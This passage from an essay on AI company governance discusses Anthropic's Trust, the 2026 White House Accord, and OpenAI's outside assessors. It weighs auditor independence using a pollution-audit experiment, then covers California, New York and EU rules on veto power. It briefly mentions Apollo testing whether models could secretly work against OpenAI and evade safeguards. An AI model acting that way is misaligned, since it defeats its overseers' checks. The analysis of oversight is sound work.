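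A share listing could make the Trust's powers easier or harder to change. With thousands of new stockholders, a supermajority would be harder to assemble. But people who buy shares on an exchange may be less patient with delays than early backers who knew about the Trust when they invested. Companies also tend to rewrite their charters before they list, which would be a convenient time to change the Trust's powers. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would keep the current rules. Anyone judging the Trust after a listing would need to know what majority could change it and whether founders and large investors held enough votes to reach that majority alone.

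Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo cites, doubted that either company's structure would restrain the profit motive. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 supports his doubt. The Trust hasn't faced a comparable public test, so there is less evidence about how it would respond to one.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump would name someone to oversee it.

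Each company has several layers of checking, which is useful if they fail for different reasons. If the chief executive runs the controls, influences who joins the committee and hires the auditor, the layers could all fail together. The president's appointee would be the only layer outside the company. But the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little more than embarrassment.

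### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI has linked its newest form of oversight to the Accord. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company's internal models and systems.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
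| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not specified | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He was still glad that OpenAI had invited the assessors in, and thought it had picked good people.

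Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher, arguing that the new terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in and know what outsiders would have to ask for. OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information with outside safety researchers. Whether or not that was fair, employees who remember it may be careful about what they tell the assessors.

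The terms contain some protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. OpenAI also has procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. It defends the restrictions as a balance between deep access and security. The security concern is fair, since an assessor's laptop could be another route for stealing a model.

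The hardest objection to answer is that OpenAI chose its own assessors. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of their teams. An assessor who hopes for a second contract has a reason to soften its criticism. Goodfire's position is particularly awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. According to the report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence.

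There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how reviewers are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for one type of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants then polluted less.

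The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Still, AI companies could use the same remedy, with an industry fund paying the assessors and an outside body assigning them.

A smaller step would be for the SSC to choose OpenAI's assessors and receive their full reports before Altman's staff could edit them. Schuett and colleagues wondered why a company willing to be audited would have its ethics board commission the audit, since the company could do so itself. The reason is that an auditor commissioned by the board would answer to the people who need the evidence. The SSC can stop a model, which none of the four assessors can do, and it would receive their findings directly rather than through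 the SAG.

### Does any law require a veto?

California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires an anonymous channel for such reports. These provisions give staff a way to report evidence of problems that their managers might prefer to keep quiet. But a company can comply with the law while leaving every decision to its chief executive.

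New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further into how companies organise themselves. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking serious risks, and to giving the people responsible enough resources and authority. The "systemic risk oversight" that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary exercise comes from this code. Signatories also commit to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, but the code doesn't require a separate body with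 the power to refuse.

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. This power is closer to a veto than anything the EU requires inside a company, though the Commission would probably use it after a release.

California's law could still make a voluntary veto harder to ignore. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If OpenAI's framework required the SSC's approval to launch a model, launching without it could break the law. OpenAI could amend the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
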